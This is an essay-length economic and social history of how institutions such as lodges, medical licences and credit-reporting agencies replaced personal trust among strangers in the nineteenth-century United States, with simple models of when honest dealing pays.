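# Rebuilding trust among strangers: cities, mail order, telephones, the early web and AI

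## Trust between people who know each other, and what strangers lack

Trust in trade means paying, lending or delivering before one can check what one will get in return. People who know each other do this every day with little thought. Several times in the last two centuries, large numbers of people began to do it with strangers as they moved to cities, ordered goods by post, answered telephones and bought from websites. Fraud followed, and new institutions partly replaced personal acquaintance as a basis for trust.

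A farmer who buys a 60-dollar sewing machine from the village shopkeeper can run a seam on it before she pays. She knows where the shopkeeper lives, she has talked to two neighbours who own the same model, and if the needle jams she can carry the machine back and complain in front of other customers. The shopkeeper knows all this too. If she instead posts the 60 dollars to a distant firm that she saw advertised in a newspaper, she does not know whether the firm exists under that name, whether the machine matches the engraving in the advertisement, or whether last month's buyers received anything. If an empty crate arrives, she can do little except write to the firm's address. The firm has little reason to fear what she tells her neighbours, since few of its customers will ever meet her.

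Sellers face the same problem when they give credit. The economist George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, quotes a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village: "I give credit to anyone who anchors regularly in our bay". The shopkeeper thought twice about giving credit to someone less familiar, and first tried to find out all about them.

That shopkeeper relied on *personal trust*, which comes from knowing someone or knowing people who know them. *Institutional trust* is trust in a stranger based on a third party's rules, records, guarantees or penalties. The third party, called a *guarantor*, vouches for the stranger. It may be a licensing board, credit agency, telephone carrier or marketplace. An *anonymization shock* is a change that makes many people deal with others whose identity and record they cannot know firsthand.

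Relying on personal trust can be expensive. Akerlof describes Indian village moneylenders who charged 15, 25 and even 50 per cent interest while the large city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10 per cent. A middleman who borrowed from a bank and undercut the moneylender would lose money, because he would not know which villagers repay and would attract those who don't. The moneylender's knowledge of his neighbours kept competitors out and let him charge high rates.

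### The condition for honest dealing

The village shopkeeper may simply be honest, but suppose he cares only about money. The sewing machine costs him 50 dollars, so he earns 10 by selling it for 60. If he sells an empty crate instead, he keeps the whole 60. His extra gain from cheating once is therefore g = 50.

Against that stands his future trade. Say he sells one machine a month, so honest trade earns v = 10 per period, and he gives each following month a weight of d = 0.9 relative to the month before it, partly from impatience and partly because he may go out of business. Next month's 10 dollars then count as 9 today, the month after as 8.1, then 7.29, and so on. The whole series adds up to d × v/(1 − d), which is 90. If p is the probability that word of the fraud gets round and ends his trade, honesty pays when

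p × d × v/(1 − d) ≥ g

This is the *condition for honest dealing*, which holds when the expected cost of being caught is at least as large as the gain from cheating once. In the village p is close to 1, so the shopkeeper would lose about 90 in future trade to gain 50. For the distant firm p might be 0.2, which makes its expected loss only 18, so cheating is profitable. Cheating stops being profitable when p reaches 50/90, or about 0.56. The weight on the future, d, matters as much as gossip does. If a seller expects to leave town soon and his d is only 0.8, his future trade is worth 40, and he will cheat even if every customer hears about it.

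Economists have used versions of this condition for decades. Avinash Dixit (2009), for example, compares the immediate net gain from cheating with the capitalised value of the cheater's later losses. Laboratory evidence supports the part about the future. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects who played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After each round the game continued with a fixed probability, which plays the role of d. Among players in their fifteenth such game, estimated first-round cooperation rose from about 20% to 81% as that probability went from 0.105 to 0.895. Among beginners it rose only from 49% to 62%, so people seem to learn the value of future dealings through the experience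 of losing them.

These experiments kept the same two players together, and each saw what the other had done, so they provide little evidence about p. But they do show that a buyer or seller has to guess what the other side will do, which the formula leaves out. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where a player unsure of the other's choice could still expect to do better by cooperating. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, first-round cooperation against a robot rose from 9.5% at a continuation probability of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7, a much sharper response than people show against other people. Honest trade can therefore fail between two parties who would both profit from it, because neither can count on the other.

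Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed that honesty can survive even when the same two people rarely meet again. In their model, two honest traders earn 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, the victim loses β, and two traders who cheat each other earn nothing. A trader who cheats today meets a new partner tomorrow, who punishes the offence by cheating in return. Compared with staying honest, the offender gains α − 1 today and loses 1 + β tomorrow. If traders give the next period a weight of δ, honesty is the better choice when δ(1 + β) ≥ α − 1. A second condition, δ(1 + β) ≥ β, ensures that the offender does at least as well by accepting the punishment and returning to good standing. With α = 2 and β = 1, both conditions hold when δ is at least one half.

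All of this assumes that tomorrow's partner knows about today's fraud. Milgrom and his co-authors locate the difficulty exactly there: strangers fail to trade honestly because news of past conduct is expensive to collect and pass on, and the rarity of repeat dealings matters much less. Their model takes its inspiration from the medieval fairs of Champagne, where a merchant could sell poor cloth and leave before anyone unrolled it. (Scholars dispute the medieval history. The logic does not depend on it.)

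In Dixit's own model, a growing town can lose some of the honesty it had when it was smaller. People are spread around a circle, where distance stands for social or economic distance. Chance brings them together in pairs, near neighbours more often than others, and news of a fraud fades as it travels away from the victim. People deal honestly with anyone closer than some threshold and cheat anyone beyond it. In a small enough circle the threshold covers everybody. When the circle outgrows the threshold, dishonest dealings appear at the far edge, and the honest range itself also shrinks. In the small circle, the people farthest from a given trader are also close to one another, so cheating one of them alerts the rest. Newcomers on the far side push those people apart, so the news no longer reliably crosses the gap, and it becomes worthwhile to cheat someone who used to be just within reach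 of gossip.

### Three repairs, and who supplies them

The distant firm, with its p of 0.2, would become honest if one of three things changed.

Records and reviews raise p. A published complaint reaches buyers who will never meet the victim, and once p passes 0.56, shipping the machine is the more profitable choice for the firm. In the model of Milgrom and colleagues, judges do this without every trader having to hear about everyone else. Traders ask the judge about one prospective partner before dealing, and a trader who did not ask cannot bring a complaint afterwards. This rule gives people a reason to consult the record and to pay for its upkeep.

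Escrow and inspection lower g, the gain from cheating. In *escrow*, a third party holds the payment until the buyer has received what was promised, so a seller who ships an empty crate earns nothing. Inspection usually leaves some room for petty cheating. If the worst the firm can get away with is a worn part that saves it 15 dollars, an expected loss of only 18 dollars is enough to deter it.

A fine F adds to a cheat's loss, so the condition becomes p × (d × v/(1 − d) + F) ≥ g. At p = 0.2 the fine must be at least 160 dollars, more than three times the gain from the fraud, because four frauds in five go unpunished. If an enforcer caught every fraud, while customers still heard of only one in five, a fine of 32 dollars would be enough. A small penalty imposed nearly every time can replace a large one imposed rarely, which matters when the offender has no money or cannot be found.

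Each way of repairing trust needs someone to keep the record, hold the money or collect the fine. Dixit borrows an example from a study of the Sicilian Mafia. A cattle rancher explained that he expected to cheat the butcher on quality and the butcher expected to cheat him on payment, so both paid a commission to a man called Peppe. A middleman like Peppe may sell information, by telling each client whether the other has a good reputation, or enforcement, by hurting anyone who cheats a client. Credit agencies also provide information, and courts backed by police provide enforcement.

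The guarantor's commission comes out of the same profit that keeps the seller honest. If the guarantor takes 2 dollars of the shopkeeper's 10 a month, the value of the shopkeeper's future trade falls from 90 dollars to 72, still more than the 50 he would gain by cheating. If the guarantor takes 5, it falls to 45, and the shopkeeper cheats even when the whole village will know. A guarantor who charges too much therefore gives clients a reason to cheat, but one who charges too little has little to lose by taking a bribe.

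Guarantors also tend to appear only when there is enough trade to support them. Courts, statutes and inspectors are expensive to set up but add little expense for each additional stranger they cover, while getting to know people takes almost no effort at first and more with every step outside one's circle. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, concluded that costly outside enforcement is useful only when the world is large enough, and that even then its net payoff may be no greater than that of a small self-governing community.

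Some experimental evidence supports the idea that strangers need such a device. In *Money and trust among strangers*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) had groups of strangers decide whether to help one another, and let some groups use tokens. Subjects trusted that a stranger would help in return for a token, and larger groups with tokens cooperated about as much as smaller ones. Groups without tokens could in principle have cooperated fully through a shared norm of punishing people who refused to help, but this proved especially hard in large groups.

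### When honest sellers leave

Dishonest sellers harm honest sellers as well as the buyers they cheat. Buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad will pay everyone the same middling price. That price is attractive to sellers of poor goods but too low for sellers of good ones, who leave the market. Average quality then drops, buyers offer less, and the next-best sellers leave too. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

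Akerlof worked through an example with used cars. Owners hold cars whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and they value each car at exactly its quality. Buyers value the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But only owners know the quality. At a price of 1, they offer only cars of quality 1 or less. Those cars average 0.5, so a buyer values them at 0.75 on average and won't pay 1. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no car is sold.

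The example is deliberately extreme, and real markets rarely vanish altogether. Akerlof's point is that the cost of fraud includes the legitimate business that dishonest dealing drives away, as well as the money that victims lose. A farmer who has heard about empty crates may never order by post, even from an honest firm.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences among the remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. He noticed that American chain restaurants cluster on the highways between cities, where customers are seldom local. Residents know which restaurants serve a good hamburger, but travellers have no neighbour to advise them and rely on a familiar sign instead.

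### Zucker's account of the United States

The sociologist Lynne Zucker applied this kind of reasoning to the American economy between 1840 and 1920. Kohn's *Trust in the Changing World*, a post for New York University's Marron Institute, quotes *Wired* magazine's summary of her thesis. Americans had mostly lived in small towns and farming communities, where a bad reputation reached everyone and neighbours broadly shared a moral outlook. From about 1850 they moved to cities, large corporations replaced small merchants, and national distributors replaced local markets. People no longer knew those they did business with and often never met them. Zucker argued that this destroyed the trust that had sustained the economy. Between 1870 and 1920 banking, insurance and legal services expanded enormously, government regulation also grew, and "the economic order was gradually reconstructed".

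Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, describes three sources of trust that Zucker distinguished. The first is past dealings, known at first hand or by reputation. The second is social likeness, such as a shared family background or ethnicity, and the third is formal structures such as professional membership, banks and legal regulation. Past dealings correspond to personal trust and formal structures to institutional trust. Likeness falls between them because it lets people trust someone they have never met, but only within their own group.

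Möllering also stresses that Zucker, unlike the economists, thinks institutions work mainly by supplying common expectations rather than by threatening cheats. People on both sides know what a bank clerk or a doctor is supposed to do. Möllering's example is the parent who does not worry each morning about handing a child over to bus drivers and teachers. Very few buyers ever work out a seller's incentives, because most people trust out of habit. The condition for honest dealing explains why the arrangement holds up when somebody is tempted to cheat.

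The thesis is broad, and the dates are probably too neat. *Wired*'s phrase about the "destruction" of trust is hard to justify, given the doubts about whether trust really fell. Some formal supports for trust also existed early. *Lawyers as Trusted Agents in Nineteenth-Century American Commerce* (2019) argues that fiduciary law, which obliges an agent to put a client's interests first, already shaped commerce in the early nineteenth century. Zucker's account still provides a sequence that readers can check against particular cases: a change throws strangers together, the old ways of knowing whom to trust stop working, and somebody builds a substitute.

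Those cases come mainly from the United States. They begin with the growing cities, where lodges, licences and diplomas took the place of knowing someone personally, and with the credit reports and banknotes of nineteenth-century trade. Next come mail-order houses and packaged brands, the telephone, and the early web with its reviews, site certificates and escrow services. The newest case is communication that AI systems write, speak or send. The earlier cases had mixed results. Buying from a distant firm became routine for most Americans, but the telephone network, after well over a century, still delivers calls that display a false number.

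## Strangers in the growing city: lodges, licences and diplomas

The share of Americans living in towns and cities rose from 10.8 per cent in 1840 to 51.2 per cent in 1920, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population* (1993). Over the same period the number of places with at least 2,500 inhabitants rose from 131 to 2,728, and their combined population from 1.8 million to 54 million. In 1920, 75.4 per cent of foreign-born people lived in such places, compared with 47.7 per cent of the native-born, according to Carter's *Percentage of foreign- and native-born persons living in urban and rural locations*.

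These figures somewhat overstate the spread of anonymity, since in a town of 2,500 most shopkeepers still know most of their customers. The rural population also more than tripled in the same 80 years, so village life did not disappear.

City dwellers often did not know the character of the people they dealt with. In *The Metropolis and Mental Life*, the Berlin sociologist Simmel (1903) argued that people in a small circle cannot help learning one another's characters, and that this affects even their business dealings. A craftsman who works to order knows his customer, but a city's producers work for "entirely unknown purchasers", so each side can calculate its own advantage without personal feeling. Simmel thought that city people protected themselves with reserve. Many did not recognise people who had been their neighbours for several years, partly because they met too many people to respond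 to each, and partly because passing contacts gave them good reason to be suspicious.

Simmel also saw some benefit in the change. Small towns watched their members closely, and he believed that a modern person "could not even breathe" in an ancient or medieval one. The gossip that kept a village shopkeeper honest also restricted everyone else's private life, and many migrants were probably glad to escape it. Simmel describes city life without measurements, and he was thinking mostly of Berlin.

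### Judging strangers by dress and by place

City dwellers still had to decide whom to buy from and whom to avoid, usually judging only by what they could see. Lofland (1973), in *A World of Strangers*, argued that people can live among strangers only because appearance and location give fairly dependable clues to who the strangers are. In older cities people relied mainly on appearance. Teaching, trading, begging and public punishment all took place in the same streets, so a passer-by could learn little from location but could recognise rank and trade by dress and speech.

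Governments tried to stop people from wearing these marks falsely. In 1651 the Massachusetts General Court set a ten-shilling fine for anyone with an estate of £200 or less who wore gold or silver lace. A French king had issued a similar edict in 1294, and his successors had to keep issuing new ones. "When identities can be donned," Lofland wrote, "they can also be appropriated." Medieval impostors put on a pilgrim's hooded gown, covered it with badges from shrines they had never visited, and collected free board at monasteries.

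This code broke down in industrial cities. New York grew from 400,000 people in the 1840s to 3.5 million by 1900, and many newcomers to such cities did not know the old signals or did not care about them. Lofland suspected that cheap factory-made clothing, which copied the cut of elite fashions, did the most damage. People then relied more on location, judging a stranger by the street or establishment where they met him. Police forces and zoning made each district more uniform, so location became a better guide to who a stranger was. Lofland attributed both largely to a middle class that wanted distance from the poor.

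Her own fieldwork covers American cities in the late 1960s. For earlier periods she relies on other scholars and deliberately blends many cities into one type, so the order of events she describes is plausible but untested. Both clues place a stranger in a class of people, which is a weak guide to whether he will return a watch.

### The confidence man and the advice books

In the spring of 1849 a well-dressed man approached strangers in New York, chatted with them, and asked whether they had enough confidence in him to trust him with their watch until the next day. According to the New York Herald's *Arrest of the Confidence Man*, published that July, his victims took him for an old acquaintance they could not place. They handed over their watches and thought he was joking when he walked off laughing. Thomas McDonald lost a gold watch worth 110 dollars this way on 12 May. Eight weeks later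 he happened to pass the thief in Liberty Street and called a policeman. The man arrested was William Thompson, who had already served time in Sing Sing prison.

Thompson's victims trusted him as people would in a village, where a genteel man who greets you as a friend almost certainly is one. Thompson had no honest trade to lose, so only punishment could deter him, but a victim was unlikely to run into him again in so large a city.

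News of the trick spread faster than news of Thompson himself. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of "confidence man", which Popik reproduces in *Confidence Man*, comes from a New Orleans newspaper of 21 June 1849, more than two weeks before his arrest. It describes a character who asks for a watch until the next day. But no reader in New Orleans or New York could have picked Thompson out of a crowd. To help, the Herald urged everyone he had robbed to visit the police court and look at him.

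Later writers made Thompson out to be a genius. Jean Braucher and Barak Orbach checked the historical record and found that Thompson, whom they call Samuel, was a clumsy thief with few victims, according to the Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Braucher & Orbach Article on Scamming*. If so, it took very little skill to exploit a stranger's trust. The historian Karen Halttunen reports that in the 1860s the police estimated that one in ten of New York's professional criminals was a confidence man.

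Publishers sold advice manuals that told young Americans how to behave among strangers, especially in the 1830s and 1840s. Halttunen studied these manuals in *Confidence Men and Painted Women* (1982). One popular handbook first appeared in 1833 and reached its sixth edition within two years. In its chapter *Advice to young men on different personalities*, Alcott taught that a boaster always deserves suspicion and that a hasty, passionate man is generally open and artless. Elsewhere he proposed testing a suspected man by looking him in the eye, describing how you would deal with someone whose integrity you doubted, and seeing whether he stayed composed. Etiquette books and fashion magazines gave detailed directions for showing one's own sincerity through dress, manners and even mourning rituals.

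By the middle of the century, as the historian Brian Ingrassia notes in Tropics of Meta's *Dog Days Classics* (2013), confidence men were reading the manuals too. The critic Gary Lindberg, whom Time quotes in *The Confidence Man in American Literature*, described the con man as someone who reduces another person's gestures "to imitable steps". The manuals already broke gestures down this way, and Kieniewicz, in *Book Reviews*, detects in them a lurking fear that swindlers would use them. Honest readers had a related problem, because they too were now practising sincerity from a book.

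The economist Michael Spence later worked out the general rule for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose anyone who passes as trustworthy gains b dollars. A sign sorts honest people from swindlers only if it costs the honest less than b and the swindlers more than b. A good coat and polished manners cost both groups about the same, so both acquired them. According to Halttunen, by the 1850s the middle class had largely stopped worrying about hypocrisy and accepted good manners as a kind of theatre. Kieniewicz thinks the worry came back in the late 1870s, with new manuals that repeated the plea for sincerity.

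### Lodges: a claim on people one had never met

Fraternal lodges offered a sign of trustworthiness that was harder to copy, because somebody else had to confirm it. The Independent Order of Odd Fellows, a mutual-aid society with English roots, had more than 200,000 members across North America by 1861, by its own count (Independent Order of Odd Fellows, 2018). Members paid dues, and their lodge supported them in sickness and helped to bury them. A member who moved from Albany to Cincinnati could expect a welcome at a lodge where he knew nobody.

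A lodge member proposed a candidate, a committee looked into his character, and the lodge voted on him. When a member travelled, he carried a paper from his home lodge, such as the Independent Order of Odd Fellows' *Traveling certificate issued by Mercantile Lodge, No. 47, to Asher Paynton*, dated New York, July 1845. The order's later dues cards worked in the same way. One that the Grand Lodge of British Columbia and Yukon reproduces let its holder visit any lodge on the continent, but only until the date to which he had paid his dues. The visitor also had to prove his identity and good standing before the presiding officer could give him the password.

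A visitor who wanted money had to pass a further check, since the card expressly gave no right to benefits. Lodges used a list of code words to ask one another about visitors, and the reply "Black" meant that the man was a fraud, whatever papers he carried. A collector on Collectors Weekly describes a grandfather's certificate from Georgia with such a list on the back. The grandfather paid three dollars on 1 August 1923, and the certificate expired on 25 November. According to *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, Odd Fellows in New Zealand had a category for members who arrived without papers and could prove themselves only by the order's secret signs.

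The short expiry date caught men whose lodge had dropped them, the identity check caught thieves, and the enquiry to the home lodge caught forgers. A genuine member who cheated his hosts risked expulsion, and with it the sick pay and funeral he had paid towards for years. The lodge therefore raised both the chance of being caught and the penalty in the condition for honest dealing. It did this by extending personal trust over a distance, since the hosts relied on the home lodge, where people knew the man.

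Outside the lodge room, no officer checked membership cards, so a swindler could appeal to members' goodwill without having to show one. According to *The Confidence-Man* on Kris Yotam's wiki, newspapers in 1855 reported on a swindler in New York who pretended to need an emergency loan. In one account, he reminded his target, a jewellery-shop employee, that they were both Freemasons.

A lodge also vouched only for people its members had chosen to admit. The Independent Order refused Black applicants. In 1843 Black New Yorkers, led by a sailor named Peter Ogden, obtained a charter from England and founded a parallel body, the Grand United Order of Odd Fellows. Women could join only the auxiliary Rebekah degree, which the order created in 1851. Lodges that paid sick benefits had reason to prefer healthy recruits, so poor health could keep a man out, as could an income too irregular for quarterly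 dues. The most precarious migrants were therefore among the least likely to have a lodge to vouch for them.

### Licences and diplomas: the case of medicine

A lodge could confirm that a man paid his dues, but not that he could treat a fever. Often his patients could not judge that either, because people recover after bad treatment and die after good treatment, so even village gossip was a poor guide to a doctor's skill. Most states had nevertheless repealed their medical licensing laws in the 1830s and 1840s, out of hostility to legal privilege, and for a generation almost anyone could practise. Diplomas were not much help. John Buchanan, the dean of a medical college in Philadelphia, sold them by the thousand until his arrest in 1880.

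States then began to license doctors through public boards. Under an Illinois law of 1877, graduates of approved schools received a licence and everyone else had to pass an examination. In *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), the sociologist Paul Starr cites reports that 1,400 of the 3,600 non-graduates then practising in Illinois left the state within a year.

West Virginia's law offered three routes to a licence: a degree from a reputable college, ten years of practice in the state, or an examination. Frank Dent had practised there since 1876, too short a time to qualify by experience. He held a diploma from a Cincinnati college that taught "eclectic" medicine, which relied largely on herbal remedies, but the board would not accept the college as reputable. Dent kept practising, and a court fined him 50 dollars. He appealed, arguing that the state had taken away his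 livelihood without due process.

In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice Stephen Field's reasoning is almost a definition of institutional trust. Anyone may need a doctor, he argued, but few people can judge a doctor's learning, so the public has to rely on a licence from an authority that can. But the board was not neutral. James Reeves, the physician who ran it, had also helped to found the state medical society and campaigned for the law, and the society's members competed with men like Dent.

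A licence helps meet the condition for honest dealing in two ways. The check at entry keeps out some people who could not do the job however much they were paid, and the threat of losing the licence gives the others a reason to deal honestly. If a licensed doctor earns 30 dollars a month more than he could in other work, and weighs the future as the village shopkeeper did, his licence is worth 270 dollars to him. Having fewer doctors raises fees, which makes the licence worth more and strengthens the incentive to behave, but at patients' expense. However, boards checked doctors thoroughly only at the start of their careers, and the threat of losing a licence is a weak incentive when nobody is checking their work.

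Because most boards relied on diplomas, a patient's trust in a doctor depended on the quality of a school the patient had never heard of. In 1910 Abraham Flexner, an educator working for the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, published a survey of all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. He had visited each school and recorded its entrance standards, income, laboratories and access to hospital patients. The schools' catalogues were no guide to any of this. In his autobiography Flexner recalled an osteopathic college in Des Moines where the dean showed him locked doors with labels such as "anatomy" and "physiology". Flexner pretended to leave town, came back, and paid the janitor five dollars to open them. Each room had chairs, a desk and a small blackboard, but no apparatus.

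Flexner recommended keeping 31 medical schools. By Starr's count, the number of American medical schools fell from 162 in 1906 to 131 in 1910 and 95 in 1915. State boards had been asking for longer and more expensive training, which schools that lived on student fees could not afford to provide. Flexner's report probably sped up a decline that the boards had started.

Poorer students lost the cheap schools and evening classes through which they had entered medicine, and Black students lost the most. Of the seven Black medical schools, Flexner thought only Howard and Meharry worth developing, and the other five had closed by 1923. Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *JAMA Network Open*, estimated that those five would have trained about 27,800 to 35,300 more doctors by 2019. The estimate depends on all five surviving and growing, which is generous given their finances, but even a fraction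 of that number would have helped patients whom white doctors and hospitals turned away.

### Did licences inform buyers or protect insiders?

Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim's *Specialization and Regulation* (2005) concluded that the evidence on state licensing laws in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries fits better with licensing as a way to help buyers judge quality than as a way to limit competition. Economists have long suspected that licensing mainly serves licence holders. If so, the laws should have cut entry and raised incomes without helping patients. Laws that solved an information problem should instead have appeared where buyers found quality hard to judge, and patients should have benefited. The paper examined what predicted a law's adoption and what happened to entry afterwards in eleven occupations. For medicine, it also examined doctors' earnings, death rates and malpractice.

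Their comparison has a weakness, since states that licensed doctors early were often changing in other ways that affected health. Anderson, Brown, Charles and colleagues (2020) tested a narrower question more rigorously in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*. States and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, so the researchers could compare maternal deaths before and after each law with deaths in places that had not yet introduced licensing. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by roughly 7 per cent.

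The evidence on exclusion is more mixed than the fate of the Black medical schools suggests. In *Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws on Minorities*, Marc Law and Mindy Marks (2009) found that licensing laws seldom reduced the share of Black workers in an occupation and often increased it where skill was hard to observe, perhaps because a licence reassured customers who would otherwise have judged their skill by race. Klein, Powell and Vorotnikov (2012) disputed this reading of the laws and the data, and the question remains open.

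A modern study found much less benefit to buyers. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) used records from a large American website where homeowners request quotes from plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. The site displayed a professional's licence only after verifying it, and the date of verification was more or less accidental, so the researchers could check whether the same person won more work once the licence appeared. The licence made no important difference, but prices and customers' ratings did. In a survey of more than 5,000 people who had recently hired someone for work at home, fewer than 1 per cent put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing that person. Across states and trades, stricter licensing went with fewer competing quotes and higher prices, and with no gain in customer satisfaction.

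Some of these homeowners may have ignored the licence because they assumed the law already required one. Ratings are also a poor measure of dangers that customers cannot see, such as bad wiring behind a wall. Still, a homeowner can tell whether a tap has stopped dripping and can read earlier customers' reviews of the plumber. A woman choosing a midwife in 1910 could judge much less and had no reviews to read, so she learned far more from a licence.

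## Credit reports and banknotes in the nineteenth-century United States

Lodge cards and medical licences vouched for people who were usually present, but wholesale merchants in New York had to judge shopkeepers a thousand miles away. Storekeepers from the interior came east once or twice a year, bought goods on credit, and paid months later from their sales. *Know Everything That Can Be Known About Everybody* (Weinberg, 2018) cites an 1858 estimate that more than 150,000 village and country stores owed city suppliers an average of 14,500 dollars each. The total would be more than half of the country's yearly output.

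Many suppliers had only letters of recommendation to judge a storekeeper by, and the storekeeper brought those himself. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage (2014), in *The Untold History of Transparency*, quote an essayist who remembered a buyer arriving with a dozen or more such letters. The writer of one had also mailed a private note to one of its intended readers, warning against the man the letter recommended. A supplier who trusted the wrong man could rarely recover much, since suing a debtor on the frontier was often hopeless.

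### The Mercantile Agency

Lewis Tappan, a New York textile merchant and abolitionist, had failed in the Panic of 1837, a financial crisis that ruined merchants across the country. In 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency to collect what a storekeeper's neighbours already thought of him, write it down, and sell it in New York. By that August the agency had 133 subscribers, mostly in the cloth and clothing trade, according to Bunk's *Rate the Room*.

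He recruited unpaid local correspondents, usually lawyers. In return for their reports, they could expect to handle the lawsuits when eastern creditors sued the people they had reported on. The agency had more than 300 correspondents by 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s. Abraham Lincoln was one of them while he practised law in Illinois.

Clerks in New York copied the reports by hand into ledgers. By 1851 there were more than 100 ledgers, each with 600 to 700 pages. A subscriber or his designated clerk came to the office and handed in a ticket with a storekeeper's name on it. An employee fetched the right ledger, propped it on a raised desk so that the visitor could not see the page, and read the entry aloud while the visitor took notes.

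Correspondents wrote about a man's character, capacity for business and capital, and mixed facts with a lot of gossip. In 1844 one judged a man honest but inattentive to his business, because he was "a 'Singer' which takes up too much of his time", and suggested watching him a little. Another described a grocer as steady but likely to fail, because he was unpopular and had an unhappy disposition. Correspondents followed some men for years. In 1855 one described Robert Brown, a Virginia planter, as a poor manager who was slow to pay but very good for his debts. Brown soon went bankrupt owing 50,000 dollars. Correspondents later reported that he was in Lynchburg, where his wife was teaching at a girls' school, and predicted that he would never make a dollar.

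Before the agency, a storekeeper who cheated one supplier could buy from another the following spring. Once it existed, every subscriber might hear of the cheating, which raised p, the chance that word gets round, in the condition for honest dealing. Tappan, a stern moralist, wanted this and wrote that his business would check "knavery". The system still depended on personal trust, because somebody in the county had to know the storekeeper.

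Tappan invited sceptical merchants to test the agency free of charge. They could bring a list of their bad debts since 1841 and see what the ledgers had recorded about those debtors when the goods were sold. This would show a merchant whether the agency had spotted the customers who didn't pay, but not how many good customers it would have told him to refuse.

### From ledgers to ratings

Visiting an office to hear an entry took time. In 1857 a rival firm, the Bradstreet Company, began selling a bound book of coded ratings that a merchant could keep on his desk, and hundreds of the Mercantile Agency's subscribers switched. Tappan's successors objected that people would draw different conclusions from the same entry, so a clerk who condensed it would be making the subscriber's decision for him. But in 1859 they published their own 519-page book, which rated firms on a scale running down from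 A No. 1, or "credit unlimited". From 1864 they rated wealth and general credit separately, since a rich man might be a bad payer and a poor man a good one. The book grew from 120,000 entries in 1864 to 1,180,000 in 1890.

The agency never found a consistent rule for turning a paragraph of gossip into a grade. Weinberg describes a preliminary study by the sociologists Bruce Carruthers and Barry Cohen, who checked which of 247 Chicago dry-goods retailers rated in 1877 got into trouble over the next seven years. Neither of the two ratings was significantly related to failure, but firms that the ledgers described as slow to pay, or as refusing to give the agency a financial statement, were more likely to fail. Only 16 firms failed, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the ledgers seem to have contained useful warnings that the clerks left out of the grades. Merchants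 also refused to share their records of who had paid on time, which are central to modern credit scoring.

### Errors, libel suits and prejudice

Storekeepers had no right to see their own entries, and some responded with what *Clarke has obtained Reports* calls "early credit rating counterintelligence." In South Carolina, merchants asked relatives and friendly creditors who subscribed to the agency to find out what the merchants' entries said, and some went to the Charleston branch to get a bad report changed.

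Some correspondents lied. In 1890 the Minter brothers, successful merchants in Sedalia, Missouri, replaced their lawyer, a young man named William Parmerlee who was also Bradstreet's local correspondent. Parmerlee boasted that he would put the brothers "under the ground in 90 days" and began sending in damaging reports. Creditors called in their loans. One of the brothers travelled to New York to show Bradstreet's managers his complete accounts, but the rumours kept coming back. The brothers won their case against Bradstreet in 1903.

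Libel suits were the main legal remedy. Anyone who spread a false and damaging statement was then liable for it, even if the mistake was honest. Judges made an exception, called privilege, for statements made in good faith to someone with a proper reason to hear them, and the credit agencies claimed it covered their reports.

In 1848 a correspondent for Tappan's agency in Norwalk, Ohio, reported that the wife of a storekeeper named John Beardsley was about to file for divorce and that his store would probably close. She had left him but had not filed. Beardsley sued, and one of the agency's managers went to jail for refusing to name the correspondent. The judge told the jury that privilege protected Tappan only if he had spoken in person to a merchant with an interest in the matter, but Tappan's clerks had been reading reports to customers' clerks. In 1851 the jury awarded Beardsley 10,000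 dollars. If the judge's ruling on privilege had stood, it would have ended any agency larger than one man. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 1870 on an unrelated point, and Beardsley gave up the case.

New York's highest court gave the agencies more protection from lawsuits, but with limits. In 1868 it protected reports on a firm to any customer with money at stake in it. In 1871 it refused to protect a notice that Bradstreet had sent to 10,000 subscribers, few of whom did business with the firm. Ratings books also went to every subscriber, so the agencies could still be sued over their most popular product.

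The books kept growing anyway. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage read the legal files of R.G. Dun & Co., as the Mercantile Agency had become, and found that the firm had protected itself by settling claims quietly, fighting hard against individual plaintiffs and promoting accounts of the law that favoured it. Earlier historians had instead credited judges with gradually recognising how useful the agencies were. Around 1907 the firm's own lawyers reviewed the American cases and concluded that privilege gave it limited protection at best. Lawmakers did little to restrain the agencies either. Madison (1974), in *The Evolution of Commercial Credit Reporting Agencies in Nineteenth-Century America*, found only one state law from the last quarter of the century that hurt them, passed by South Dakota in 1891.

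Legislators in Pennsylvania and Missouri proposed making the agencies pay subscribers who lost money on inaccurate reports. Without such laws, an agency probably ran more risk by condemning a sound firm than by praising a shaky one. Consistent with this, both big agencies were more likely to drop a prominent merchant from the book than to print a very low grade for him.

Correspondents also wrote down their prejudices. In Montreal, where the agency also had reporters, an 1852 entry described a hatter as "Said to be a very honest Jew". Other entries were harsher, such as "Jew, cannot trust". Tulchinsky (1990), in *Said to be a very honest Jew*, found that reporters expressed more prejudice against Jewish merchants than against Scots, Irish or French-Canadian ones. The Jewish Historical Society of South Carolina quotes similar entries from Charleston, including one that described a drugstore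 as "JEWS from A to Z". Occasionally a reporter counted a Jewish connection in a firm's favour because he expected it to bring in Jewish customers.

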